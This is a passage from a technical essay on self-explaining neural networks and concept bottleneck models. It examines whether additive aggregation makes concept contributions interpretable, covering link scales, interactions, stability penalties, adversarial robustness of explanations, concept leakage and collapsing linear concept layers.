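Removing the first concept lowers the output by z_1(z_1² + z_1z_2 + z_2²), and removing the second lowers it by z_2(z_1² + z_1z_2 + z_2²). The factor in brackets is positive unless both contributions are zero, so each effect has the same sign as its contribution, and the ratio of the effects is exactly z_1/z_2. With wheels at 1.8 and headlights at 0.6, the effects are 8.42 and 2.81, so wheels matter three times as much, matching the ratio of their contributions. But in a photograph without headlights, the same contribution of 1.8 from wheels has an effect of only 5.83, so contributions can be compared within each photograph but not between the two.

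## Do generalised linear models meet the requirements?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write, right after Definition 3.3, that generalised linear models belong to the class it defines. They give no proof, and the claim seems to conflict with logistic regression, one of the most common generalised linear models. Its last step applies the logistic function to a sum, which makes the concepts interact. Whether the claim holds depends on which number counts as the model's output.

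A generalised linear model predicts μ, the expected value of an outcome. It forms a weighted sum of the inputs, as linear regression does, and passes the sum through a fixed curve F. Statisticians usually describe the curve in the opposite direction, by a link function ℓ that maps the expected outcome to the weighted sum:

ℓ(μ) = c + θ_1x_1 + … + θ_kx_k

Linear regression uses the identity link, ℓ(μ) = μ. Logistic regression predicts the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome and uses the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as its link. The odds p/(1 − p) are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no, so a probability of 0.8 gives odds of 4. Poisson regression predicts counts and uses the logarithm, which keeps the expected count positive. In SENN's terms, the concepts are the raw inputs x_i, each relevance θ_i is the same for every example, and the contributions are z_i = θ_ix_i.

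### Link scale and output scale

On the link scale, which is the scale of the weighted sum, the aggregation is a plain sum plus a constant and meets all three requirements. On the output scale, which is the scale of the reported prediction, it is

g(z_1, …, z_k) = F(c + z_1 + … + z_k)

The order of the contributions still makes no difference. But the mixed derivative with respect to any two of them is the second derivative of F at the sum, which is zero everywhere only if F is a straight line. So Definition 3.3 admits linear, logistic and Poisson regression if f(x) is the weighted sum, but of these, only linear regression if f(x) is the expected outcome. The 2018 paper does not specify a scale, and its claim is true only on the link scale.

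For logistic regression, the mixed derivative on the output scale is

∂²p/∂z_i∂z_j = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

which is zero only at p = 0.5. Below 0.5 it is positive, so raising one contribution makes another count for more. Above 0.5 it is negative, because the probability has less and less room to rise.

Suppose the contributions from the vehicle photograph (1.8 for wheels, −0.5 for grass and 0.6 for headlights) are in log-odds. The table shows the effect of removing wheels for two values of the intercept c.

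| | Intercept 0 | Intercept 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds with and without wheels | 1.9 and 0.1 | 4.9 and 3.1 |
| Probability with and without wheels | 0.870 and 0.525 | 0.993 and 0.957 |
| Odds with and without wheels | 6.69 and 1.11 | 134 and 22.2 |
| Fall in probability | 0.345 | 0.036 |
| Factor by which the odds fall | 6.05 | 6.05 |

Wheels change the probability almost ten times as much in the first column as in the second, although their contribution is 1.8 in both. Subtracting 1.8 from the log-odds divides the odds by e^1.8 = 6.05 in both columns. The intercept of 3 could equally be a fourth concept with a contribution of 3, so the effect of wheels on the probability depends on the other concepts.

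*Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification* (2015) proves the same for models that add up a curve for each predictor. It also warns that the separate curves may absorb part of any interaction in the true log-odds and mislead the reader.

According to *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (2022), some programs that compute Shapley values for tree models return them on the link scale. Software does not always make the scale obvious, so users may mistake these values for changes in probability.

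### Interactions that nobody put into the model

Researchers who want an interaction on the link scale add a product term β_12x_1x_2 to the weighted sum. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, work out how the effect of x_1 on the probability then depends on x_2. For a logistic model, the mixed derivative is

β_12 p(1 − p) + (β_1 + β_12x_2)(β_2 + β_12x_1) p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

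where β_1 and β_2 are the ordinary coefficients. If β_12 is zero, the second part still leaves β_1β_2 p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). The interaction in the probability can therefore exist without a product term. With one, it can have the opposite sign to β_12, and it can be positive for one person and negative for another. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, had already warned that standard software does not calculate its statistical significance. Their review of 13 economics journals found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

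When both inputs are either present or absent, Norton and colleagues replace the derivative with a difference between four predicted probabilities, which is the four-term difference used earlier to test for separability. For wheels and headlights in the photograph, with the intercept at 0, it is

0.870 − 0.525 − 0.786 + 0.378 = −0.063

So wheels raise the probability by about 6 percentage points less when headlights are present. Radean, who wrote a later program for such calculations, prefers differences to derivatives because a one-unit increase is easier to explain than a "very small" one.

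Other nonlinear links have the same effect. *Non-significant p-values?*, an article on logistic regression, points out that the link creates an interaction on the natural scale of the outcome whether or not the model includes an interaction term. *Interactions between latent variables in count regression models* calls this a "natural" interaction in Poisson regression. The expected count in a Poisson model is e raised to the weighted sum, just as the odds are in logistic regression, so the odds in the table can also be read as expected counts. With the same contributions, removing wheels lowers the expected count by 5.6 if the intercept is 0 and by 112 if it is 3.

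The choice of scale can even reverse a conclusion. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulate a company that tests whether mentoring keeps employees from quitting during a pandemic, when some of them work on site and others remotely. A logistic regression on 10,000 simulated employees gives these results:

| | Remote | On site |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of quitting without mentoring | 4.5% | 46.0% |
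| Probability of quitting with mentoring | 1.1% | 32.1% |
| Change in log-odds | −1.46 | −0.59 |
| Change in percentage points | −3.4 | −13.9 |
| Relative reduction | 76% | 30% |

Mentoring works better for remote employees when its effect is measured in log-odds or as a relative reduction, but better for on-site employees when it is measured in percentage points, and all three descriptions are correct.

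Academic disciplines differ over which scale to use. Rohrer and Arslan report that psychologists tend to interpret the coefficient on the link scale, but according to an editorial comment in the *American Sociological Review*, "the case is closed" against doing so. Uri Simonsohn, discussing the sign reversal on the blog Data Colada, distinguishes conceptual interactions, in which the variables influence each other, from mechanical ones, which come from the model's nonlinearity. Rohrer and Arslan think the choice of scale should depend on the decision being made. A company that wants to keep as many people as possible during the pandemic should mentor those on site, because mentoring prevents more resignations there.

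Psychologists have an additional problem that does not arise for a SENN. They rarely know how a response probability relates to the unobserved quantity they want to study, such as the strength of a memory. In *On interpretation of interactions* (1978), Loftus argues that the probability is interesting only as a sign of that quantity, and that researchers must specify how the two are related. With an interpretable model, anyone can look up the link function, so the only question is which scale helps the reader.

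### Interactions that disappear on another scale

An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing transformation T of the output makes it disappear. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km drive, where going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes from an original speed of 40 km/h but only about 14 minutes from 60 km/h. The original speed and the increase interact when the output is travel time, but they add when it is speed in km/h.

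An interaction is not removable if one factor reverses the direction of another factor's effect, because a strictly increasing transformation never changes which of two outputs is larger. Wagenmakers and colleagues call an interaction "borderline nonremovable" if one factor has no effect at some level of the other. The maximum is such a case because wheels have no effect when headlights contribute more. No strictly increasing T can make this zero effect equal to the effect wheels have otherwise.

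Few researchers seem to know this. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed hypothetical results to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, and only four recognised the removable interaction as removable. Wagenmakers's team also classified 66 interactions reported in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and found only four clearly nonremovable, though they had to judge nearly half of the 66 by eye.

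The mentoring interaction is removable, because adding about 8.3 times the probability to the log-odds gives a strictly increasing scale on which mentoring has the same effect in both groups. There is no other reason to use this scale. Such a scale is easy to find for only four numbers, so removability is more informative when a single transformation has to work for all possible contributions.

Additive conjoint measurement is the theory of when such a transformation exists. Gérard Debreu published it in 1960 in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, and R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey developed it independently in 1964. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* describes the problem in terms close to those used here, as whether a monotonic rescaling of the outcome can remove the interaction.

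With two contributions, the problem can be described geometrically using three families of curves: the lines on which the first contribution is constant, the lines on which the second is constant, and the curves on which the output is constant. If the output is additive after rescaling, then suitably stretching the two axes turns each family into parallel straight lines. Debreu's proof relies on a theorem that characterises such families.

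With three or more contributions, a simpler condition is enough. If we fix some contributions and rank all combinations of the others by output, the ranking must not depend on the fixed values. Root and Sadler (2026), in *A Theory of Network Games Part I*, cite Debreu for the corresponding result in which a consumer's preferences over at least three goods replace the output. They also note that the additive scale is unique apart from its unit and zero point.

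For logistic regression, this unique scale is the log-odds. The log-probability is not additive, because removing wheels divides the probability by 1.66 when the intercept is 0 and by 1.04 when it is 3. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) accordingly defines separate criteria for interactions on the log-risk and log-odds scales.

### A test with three or more concepts

If g is smooth and all its slopes are positive, we can test for removable interactions without looking for T. Compute the ratio of two slopes:

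R_ij = (∂g/∂z_i) / (∂g/∂z_j)

Economists call this the marginal rate of substitution. It measures how much of contribution j would make up for a small loss of contribution i. If T(g) = φ_1(z_1) + … + φ_k(z_k), then ∂g/∂z_i = φ_i′(z_i)/T′(g). The factor T′(g) cancels in the ratio, which leaves

R_ij = φ_i′(z_i)/φ_j′(z_j)

No third contribution appears in this expression, so if R_ij changes when some other contribution changes, the interaction is not removable.

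The converse also holds if there are at least three contributions. Take exactly three, and suppose that no ratio depends on the contribution it leaves out. Since R_12 = R_13/R_23 by definition, and R_12 does not depend on z_3, we can set z_3 to any fixed value b on the right-hand side:

R_12(z_1, z_2) = R_13(z_1, b) / R_23(z_2, b)

The ratio is therefore a function of z_1 divided by a function of z_2. The other ratios split the same way, so the three slopes of g are everywhere proportional to p_1(z_1), p_2(z_2) and p_3(z_3) for some positive functions p_i. If we integrate each p_i and add the integrals, we get a sum S whose slopes have the same proportions. On a box, g is then a strictly increasing function of S.

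With only two contributions, there is no third to vary, so we have to check directly whether the ratio splits. The converse can also fail for concepts that are only present or absent. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that the simpler condition guarantees an additive scale only if at least three components are "solvable", which roughly means they can vary finely enough to offset changes in the others.

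A generalised linear model with an increasing link meets the requirements because its slopes with respect to the contributions are all equal, so the ratio between any two is 1. Conversely, any function whose slopes are always equal depends only on the sum of the contributions, so it can be written as F(c + z_1 + … + z_k).

Noisy-OR also passes. It combines possible causes, each of which would produce the outcome with probability p_i, independently of the others:

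g(p_1, …, p_k) = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k)

With p_1 = 0.8 and p_2 = 0.5, the output is 0.9. Removing the first cause lowers it by 0.4, though that cause alone would raise it by 0.8. The ratio of the first two slopes is (1 − p_2)/(1 − p_1), which contains no other cause. As long as no p_i equals 1, taking logarithms gives the additive scale:

−log(1 − g) = −log(1 − p_1) − … − log(1 − p_k)

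On this scale, the two causes add 1.61 and 0.69, for a total of 2.30. Listing the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 would suggest that the first cause matters 1.6 times as much as the second, but on this scale it matters 2.3 times as much. An explanation of a noisy-OR should therefore list the logarithms. Logistic regression needs no conversion because its contributions are already in log-odds.

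The sum plus the maximum preserves signs but fails the test. Compare two combinations of wheels and headlights, (1.8, 0.6) and (1.5, 1.0). When grass contributes −0.5, the outputs are 3.7 and 3.5, so the first combination ranks higher. When grass contributes 2, the outputs are 6.4 and 6.5, so the second ranks higher. If a strictly increasing transformation made g additive, the term for grass would be the same for both combinations and could not change their order, so no such transformation can remove the interaction.

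### When a positive contribution lowers the output

So far every link has been increasing, which guarantees that a positive contribution raises the expected outcome. Some links are decreasing. Gamma regression, which analysts use for positive quantities such as costs and durations, often has the inverse link ℓ(μ) = 1/μ. The mean is then the reciprocal of the weighted sum, and its slope with respect to each contribution is

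∂μ/∂z_i = −1/(c + z_1 + … + z_k)²

This is always negative, so P2 fails on the output scale. With the contributions from the photograph and an intercept of 0, the sum is 1.9 and the mean is 0.53. Removing wheels reduces the sum to 0.1 and raises the mean to 10. A reader who sees +1.8 next to wheels will expect removing it to lower the mean. Travel time over a fixed distance similarly rises as speed falls, because it is distance divided by speed.

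Using −1/μ as the link fixes the problem. The contributions and the intercept change sign, the predictions stay the same, and a positive contribution raises the mean.

Softmax causes a more serious failure. This function turns a list of scores, one for each class, into probabilities. The scores are called logits, and if s_A is the logit of class A, then

p_A = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B) + …)

where the denominator includes every class. Suppose there are two classes with equal logits, so that each has a probability of 0.5. A concept then adds 1 to the logit of A and 3 to the logit of B. Its contribution to A is positive, but the probability of A falls to 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119.

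Explaining only the predicted class (B in this example) does not prevent the problem. If the other concepts give A a lead of 4, the model predicts A with a probability of 0.982 without this concept and 0.881 with it. The explanation of A lists a contribution of +1 for this concept, although the concept made A less likely.

The remedy is to report each concept's contribution to the difference between two logits:

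log(p_A/p_B) = s_A − s_B

If the logits are sums of contributions, so is their difference, and our concept contributes 1 − 3 = −2 to it. This has the right sign, and the concept divides the odds of A against B by e² ≈ 7.4. Taking the difference also cancels anything a concept adds equally to every logit. A concept that adds 5 to every logit changes no probability, but it would look important in a list of contributions to A's logit.

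With more than two classes, an explanation has to name the class it compares with. Let a_A, a_B and so on be the concept's contributions to the logits. Adding the concept raises the probability of A exactly when

e^(a_A) > p_A e^(a_A) + p_B e^(a_B) + …

where the probabilities are those without the concept. The right-hand side is an average over all classes, so the answer depends on which rivals are strong. Suppose the concept adds 1 to A, 3 to B and nothing to C. If the probabilities of A, B and C start at 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49, that of A rises to 0.66. If they start at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, it falls to 0.12. No transformation of A's probability can remove this interaction, because the direction of the effect changes. The two differences are the same in both cases, −2 for A against B and +1 for A against C.

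A natural choice is to compare the predicted class with the runner-up, which explains why the model predicted one rather than the other. With many classes, this leaves out most comparisons, but a single number per concept could not convey them all.

### Which scale to report

An explanation should list contributions on the scale on which the model adds them, and name that scale. The scale is log-odds for logistic regression and differences between logits for softmax. The reason for restricting g was to give contributions fixed effects that sum to the total, and they have such effects only on this scale.

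People who think in probabilities cannot tell from a log-odds contribution of 1.8 whether removing wheels would lower the probability by 35 percentage points or by 4, unless they also know the total. They may not understand the unit either. Norton and colleagues describe the odds ratio as "the ratio of ratios, and honestly, who understands that?"

*Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) works through the conversion between risk and odds. A user with a risk of 10% has odds of 0.111. If a change in a feature multiplies the odds by five, the new odds are 0.556, which the user has to convert back to get a risk of 36%. The same change raises a risk of 50% to 83%, an increase of 33 percentage points rather than 26.

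These differences can matter more than the log-odds. A treatment that halves the odds of a disease lowers a risk of 50% to 33% but a risk of 2% only to about 1%, so a doctor weighing the benefit against side effects needs the absolute figures. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) notes that the benefit on the risk scale varies because patients start with different risks and because the treatment may work differently for them on the modelling scale. A list in log-odds separates these two causes.

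Replacing the list with changes in probability would be worse. Suppose two concepts each contribute 3 to the log-odds and the intercept is 0. The probability is 0.998. Removing either concept lowers it only to 0.953, so each seems to matter little, but removing both lowers it to 0.5. Changes in probability can also alter the order of the concepts by absolute size. If the log-odds are 4, removing a contribution of 1 lowers the probability by 2.9 points, while removing a contribution of −1.1 raises it by only 1.2.

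It seems best to report the contributions in log-odds with the intercept, the total and the final probability, and to add the change in probability for any concept the reader asks about. Rohrer and Arslan similarly recommend supplementing logistic coefficients with predicted probabilities. For some questions, the log-odds are enough. If the model predicts "vehicle" whenever the probability exceeds 0.5 (log-odds above 0), a reader can see that without wheels the photograph would still be classified as a vehicle, because the remaining log-odds would be 1.9 − 1.8 = 0.1.

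The exact choice of link often matters less. In *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a simulation with 100 observations gives similar fitted probabilities for four links. The probit link, which uses the normal distribution, is extremely close to the logit after rescaling by a factor of 1.7. The ratios between contributions are therefore nearly the same under these two links, although the units differ.

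A linear probability model makes the probability itself additive by applying linear regression directly to a yes-or-no outcome, so each contribution is a change in probability. But its predictions can fall below 0 or rise above 1, as they can in the same simulation. *Rethinking Log Odds* proposes a compromise that keeps the accuracy of a logistic model but approximates its curve with a straight line to make the coefficients easier to read. The line still has to stop at 0 and 1 for the output to remain a probability. The contributions add up exactly between those limits, but beyond them small changes in a contribution have no effect, and the concepts interact again.

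## Can concepts still interact when the aggregation is a plain sum?

A plain sum prevents contributions from interacting only after the model has computed them. Each relevance θ_i(x) can depend on the whole input, so one concept may change another's contribution before the sum.

Suppose a model looks at photographs of a staircase and predicts whether its lamp is on. Two switches control the lamp, which is on when exactly one of them is up. The activations h_1 and h_2 are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Take the relevances

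θ_1 = 1 − h_2 and θ_2 = 1 − h_1

A plain sum of the contributions is then

f = h_1(1 − h_2) + h_2(1 − h_1) = h_1 + h_2 − 2h_1h_2

| Switches up | Contributions | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 |
| First | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0, 0 | 0 |

The model computes exclusive-or, which no additive function of the two activations can compute. The four-term difference for the whole model is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, although it is always zero for g alone.

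With both switches up, the explanation is the pairs (1, 0) and (1, 0), so a reader will conclude that neither switch matters. But moving the first switch down changes h_1 to 0 and raises θ_2 from 0 to 1, so the output goes from 0 to 1.

The result depends on how we remove the concept. Setting the first switch's relevance to zero, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do in their tests, leaves the output at 0. They consider this more reliable than blacking out pixels, and it is less ambiguous. But it holds all the other relevances fixed, so it cannot detect interactions in which removing one concept changes the relevance of another.

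Without further conditions, a plain sum can represent almost any function. If h_1(x) is never zero, any function F(x) can be written this way by setting θ_1(x) = F(x)/h_1(x) and all the other relevances to zero. The division of credit is also arbitrary. If wheels have an activation of 2 and headlights 3, a model that outputs their product can assign them contributions of 6 and 0, 0 and 6, or 3 and 3 without changing its predictions.

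### The stability condition and the gradient penalty

Property P3 of Definition 3.3 is meant to prevent this arbitrariness. For every input x_0, there must be a distance δ and a constant L such that

‖θ(x) − θ(x_0)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x_0)‖

for all inputs x within δ of x_0, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. L limits how much the relevances can change relative to the activations, and it may vary from one input to another. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also considered a single L for all pairs of inputs, but thought it might be too restrictive for real data.

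The switch model satisfies even this stricter version. If the activations change by (a, b), the relevances change by (−b, −a), which has the same length, so L = 1 works everywhere. P3 holds whenever the relevances are a smooth function of the activations and the activations vary continuously with the input. P3 excludes relevances that differ between neighbouring inputs with identical activations, because the right-hand side is then zero. A concept's relevance can therefore still depend on the activations of other concepts, but it cannot change locally with input details that no concept captures.

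Training does not impose P3 directly. It adds a penalty to the loss, multiplied by a constant λ:

‖∇_x f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

Here ∇_x f contains the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs, and J_h contains the slopes of the activations. If the relevances were constant, the two terms would be equal. For a plain sum, the product rule turns the penalty into

‖h_1∇_xθ_1 + … + h_k∇_xθ_k‖

so it measures how the relevances change, weighted by the activations.

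For the switches, we can treat the activations as the inputs. The slopes of the output are then 1 − 2h_2 and 1 − 2h_1, and subtracting the relevances leaves −h_2 and −h_1. The penalty is 0 with both switches down, 1 with one up and √2 with both up. No other relevances could lower this last value, because with both switches up the relevances must sum to zero to give an output of 0, and every such pair is at least √2 from the slopes (−1, −1). The penalty therefore discourages exclusive-or, although P3 allows it.

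### Interaction with no penalty

Even a penalty of zero does not rule out interaction. Consider the function f = √(h_1h_2) for positive activations, with relevances equal to its slopes:

θ_1 = ½√(h_2/h_1) and θ_2 = ½√(h_1/h_2)

Each contribution θ_ih_i is then ½√(h_1h_2), so the contributions sum to f, and the penalty is zero everywhere. At h = (4, 9), the relevances are 0.75 and 1/3, the contributions are 3 and 3, and the output is 6. But the output falls to zero as h_1 does, so removing the first concept lowers the output by 6, twice its contribution. Removing the second concept has the same effect.

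The relevances are still accurate for small changes. Raising h_1 from 4 to 4.1 raises the output by 0.0745, close to the 0.075 calculated from the relevance. The contribution of 3 comes from extending this slope down to h_1 = 0, where it no longer applies.

The function f = √(h_1² + h_2²) avoids the instability that arises when θ_1 grows without limit as h_1 approaches zero. Its slopes, h_1/f and h_2/f, never exceed 1 in size, and P3 holds everywhere except where both concepts are absent. At h = (3, 4), the output is 5 and the contributions are 1.8 and 3.2, but removing only the first concept lowers the output by just 1, and removing only the second lowers it by just 2.

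Both functions double when all the activations double. If the concepts are the inputs, Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions shows that a zero penalty requires f(th) = tf(h) for every positive t. The relevances are then slopes of f that stay constant along any ray from h = 0. If P3 also holds at h = 0, the relevances must approach the same values there along every ray. They are therefore constant everywhere, and the model is linear.

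Together, P3 and the penalty therefore exclude interaction only if the penalty is exactly zero over the whole region, including the point where every concept is absent. Training only keeps the penalty low on the training examples. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's experiments with handwritten digits, the penalty's weight, λ, was 0.0002.

### Is local linearity enough?

The reviewer who objected that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's paper only moves the uninterpretability elsewhere also argued that stability in a small region is not enough, because people need to compare an input with the entire data space to understand why it gets a particular output.

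According to the paper, SENN is meant to be interpretable locally but not globally, because global interpretability would mean giving up modelling capacity. The paper locates that capacity in the network that computes the relevances, which was more complex than the concept encoder in every experiment. For the small colour photographs, the relevance network had five convolutional layers (which scan an image for patterns), while the encoder had two.

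Local linearity is useful for some questions, such as how a slightly higher income would change a loan applicant's score, provided that income is one of the concepts and the penalty has worked. But readers of a list of contributions are likely to compare the input with one in which a concept is absent, which is usually a large change. The reviewer's objection seems right to me for that comparison.

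### An exact sum with changing weights

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a much larger image classifier whose weights also depend on the input. A sparse autoencoder turns the network's internal representation into thousands of concepts, and the later layers receive only what the autoencoder reconstructs from those concepts. Each class score is an exact sum of concept contributions. In one photograph, a concept for the colour yellow accounts for 4.3% of the "school bus" score.

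The sum is exact because of the network's B-cos layers. A unit in such a layer has a weight vector ŵ of length 1 and computes

(ŵ · x) |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

where cos(ŵ, x) is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input, and B is a fixed number. For any particular input the second factor is just a number, so the output is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights ŵ|cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1). Stacking several layers preserves this form. But the cosine depends on all the inputs together, so changing one of them changes every weight.

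For example, suppose a single unit has B = 2 and ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), and two concepts have activations of 4 and 3. The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is 4.8 × 0.96 = 4.608.

| | First concept | Second concept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution with the unit's own weights | 2.304 | 2.304 | 4.608 |
| Slope times activation | 1.659 | 2.949 | 4.608 |
| Fall in output when removed | 2.688 | 3.168 | 5.856 |

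The first two rows each sum exactly to the output, but they divide it differently, and neither matches the effects of removing concepts. Contributions can therefore sum to the output without each one equaling its concept's effect.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested FaCT's contributions by deleting concepts from most to least important and recording how quickly the class score and accuracy fell. They used eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. Both measures fell faster with FaCT's ranking than with rankings based on saliency or Sobol indices, two other measures of importance. In early layers, part of the drop came from a few concepts that were active in every image, but FaCT's ranking still performed best when those concepts were left in place.

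This is good evidence that the contributions identify important concepts, but it concerns their order, not their exact size. The comparison with Sobol indices was also somewhat uneven, because the large number of concepts limited Parchami-Araghi and colleagues to 4 sampling designs instead of the 32 in earlier work. Even 4 designs required more than 32,000 runs of the network per image.

FaCT's concepts can also affect each other before the model computes any contributions. The autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the strongest concepts at each position in the image, usually 16 or 32, so a strong concept can exclude a weaker one. Exact sums are still feasible on a large scale. On ImageNet, FaCT's accuracy was less than 3% below that of the B-cos networks it was built on.

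### Are the explanations stable?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested stability by searching near each input for the point that maximised the change in the explanation relative to the change in the concepts. SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than LIME, SHAP and the other methods they tried. The search for SENN used gradients, while the search for the other methods was black-box and limited to 40 or 200 evaluations. The weaker search may have missed some of the other methods' worst cases, so this difference probably did not favour SENN.

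They also compared explanations for two people in the recidivism data who differed only in whether the data recorded them as African American. The explanations were more consistent with each other when training included the gradient penalty. On handwritten digits, the penalty reduced accuracy only slightly, from 99.11% with λ = 0 to 98.7% with λ = 1, the largest value tried.

Four graduate students got less encouraging results when they rebuilt SENN from the paper. Elbaghdadi reports in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks* that they reached similar accuracies on the digits and recidivism data, but that accuracy fell significantly more than in the original paper as they increased the penalty. They also struggled to find examples whose explanations made sense, and the ones they found were not typical. They judged the explanations themselves, without independent raters, and both data sets are simple.

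For SENN, the original stability test measures changes in the relevances relative to changes in the activations, so it cannot detect activations that change a lot when the picture barely changes.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) exploited this gap in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then altered images so that the predicted digit stayed the same while the activations moved towards those of an image from another class. Each pixel could change by at most 0.3, which is not a small change if the pixels range from 0 to 1, though a person would still recognise the digit.

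In one example, the model still classified the altered image as a 9, but its activations resembled those of a 2. Across the test set, an altered image's activations were typically closer to those of an image from another class than an ordinary image's were to those of its nearest neighbour in its own class.

The relevances hardly changed, although Zheng and colleagues had expected the model to assign them as if it had received a 2. This result supports the reviewer's objection. When two images have nearly the same activations and the model adds up the contributions, only the relevances can explain why it calls one a 9 and the other a 2. P3 allows this because it compares only neighbouring inputs. The version with a single L for all inputs would have required similar relevances for both images.

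The second model they attacked, PrototypeDL, has constant relevances and so meets P3 trivially, with L = 0. Its activations are distances to 15 learned prototypes, each of which looks like a digit. For one image of a 2, the attack increased the distance to the nearest prototype of a 2 from 0.23 to 1.12. The nearest prototype overall was then a 0, at 0.94, although the model still predicted a 2. Constant relevances therefore do not protect an explanation if the concept encoder is vulnerable to attack.

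The SENN figures may be unreliable. Elbaghdadi reports that the public implementation seemed to contain a major bug, so the students wrote their own. Zheng and colleagues used code they received from Alvarez-Melis, and it is unclear whether that code had the same bug. The PrototypeDL result does not depend on it.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

An activation can also contain information about things other than its own concept. Researchers call this leakage. Let c_1 and c_2 be 1 if a photograph really shows wheels and headlights, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the encoder computes the activation for wheels as

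h_1 = 0.7c_1 + 0.3c_1c_2

This is a perfect wheel detector if we count anything above 0.5 as "wheels". But with a relevance of 2, wheels contribute 1.4 without headlights and 2 with them. The contribution of wheels therefore depends on headlights, even though g is a plain sum and the relevances are constant.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that a concept bottleneck model must be able to predict each concept from its own unit, but nothing stops the unit from encoding more than that concept. In the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input.

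To measure leakage, they left some properties of the images out of the concept list and checked how much the units revealed about them beyond what the true concepts did. In Shapes3D, a set of pictures of coloured objects, the task was to name the object's shape, and the omitted properties included the floor and wall colours. The units of an ordinary concept bottleneck model removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about these colours, compared with 45.5% for a network trained without concepts. They also removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. For bird photographs the figure was only 3.8%, the same as for the network without concepts, so leakage varies widely between data sets.

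Almudévar and colleagues then added a training penalty that makes each unit predictable from its own concept, which discourages the unit from storing anything else. The table compares the task accuracy of the ordinary model with that of the model trained with the strongest penalty.

| Data set | Ordinary model | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects (Shapes3D) | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 73.8% | 70.5% |
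| Birds (CUB) | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The models recognised the concepts almost as well as before, so the lost accuracy must have come mainly from leaked information. In the first row, the listed concepts were not enough to identify the shape, but a user who saw the ordinary model's perfect score would have assumed they were.

Leakage also undermines corrections by users. Overwriting a unit with the right value for its concept removes or alters any other information in the unit. In some of the experiments, correcting several concepts increased the ordinary model's error. Corrections worked better with moderate versions of the penalty.

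Elbaghdadi and the other students tried a different remedy, replacing SENN's concept encoder with one that encourages the concepts to vary independently, so that one might capture a digit's width and another its slant. The concepts became easier to interpret, but some still overlapped.

### When the concept layer drops out

Interactions are not the only thing that conditions on g and the relevances fail to catch. In an extreme case, a model satisfies all of them although its concepts mean nothing. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how this happens in several recent models, including LF-CBM and VLG-CBM. These models take an image's embedding, a list of numbers from a pretrained network, and compute concept activations as W_c e, where e is the embedding and W_c a matrix of weights. A second matrix, W_f, turns the activations into class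 scores:

W_f(W_c e) = (W_f W_c)e = We

The two matrices collapse into one, W, which is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, e_1 and e_2, and the best score for a class is 3e_1 + e_2. If the concepts are e_1 and e_2, the final layer uses weights of 3 and 1. If the concepts are e_1 + e_2 and e_1 − e_2, weights of 2 and 1 give the same score. For an image with e = (1, 2), the score is 5 in both cases, but the contributions are 3 and 2 with the first pair of concepts and 6 and −1 with the second. We cannot tell from the model's accuracy which pair is meaningful, or whether either is.

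The relevances in such a model are constant and the aggregation is a sum, so P1, P2 and P3 hold and the gradient penalty is zero. Of the formal conditions on the quality of the explanation, the model fails only P4, which requires the concepts to be interpretable.

Tapli and colleagues replaced sensible concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" and, separately, with terms from Roman law. Linear models still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the concept set makes no difference to these models, which is slightly too strong. A small concept set does restrict the classifier. For example, no weight on the single concept e_1 + e_2 can produce the score 3e_1 + e_2. The random set contained 2,500 strings, so it placed little restriction on the classifier.

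As a remedy, they put a ReLU step between two linear layers in the concept encoder, so that the matrices no longer collapse. Accuracy then depended on the concepts and was about 25 percentage points lower with random strings than with relevant concepts. It was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the meaningless concepts must have carried much information about the classes. A nonlinear encoder prevents the collapse but not the leakage, and it also lets concepts interact inside the encoder. Tapli and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely compare relevant and irrelevant concept sets, a test that needs no access to the relevances or to g.

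## What does additive aggregation cost in accuracy, and do people understand it better?

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola trained only models that used a plain sum, so their experiments cannot show how additive aggregation affects accuracy. Measuring that would require at least two models with the same concepts and different aggregation functions g.

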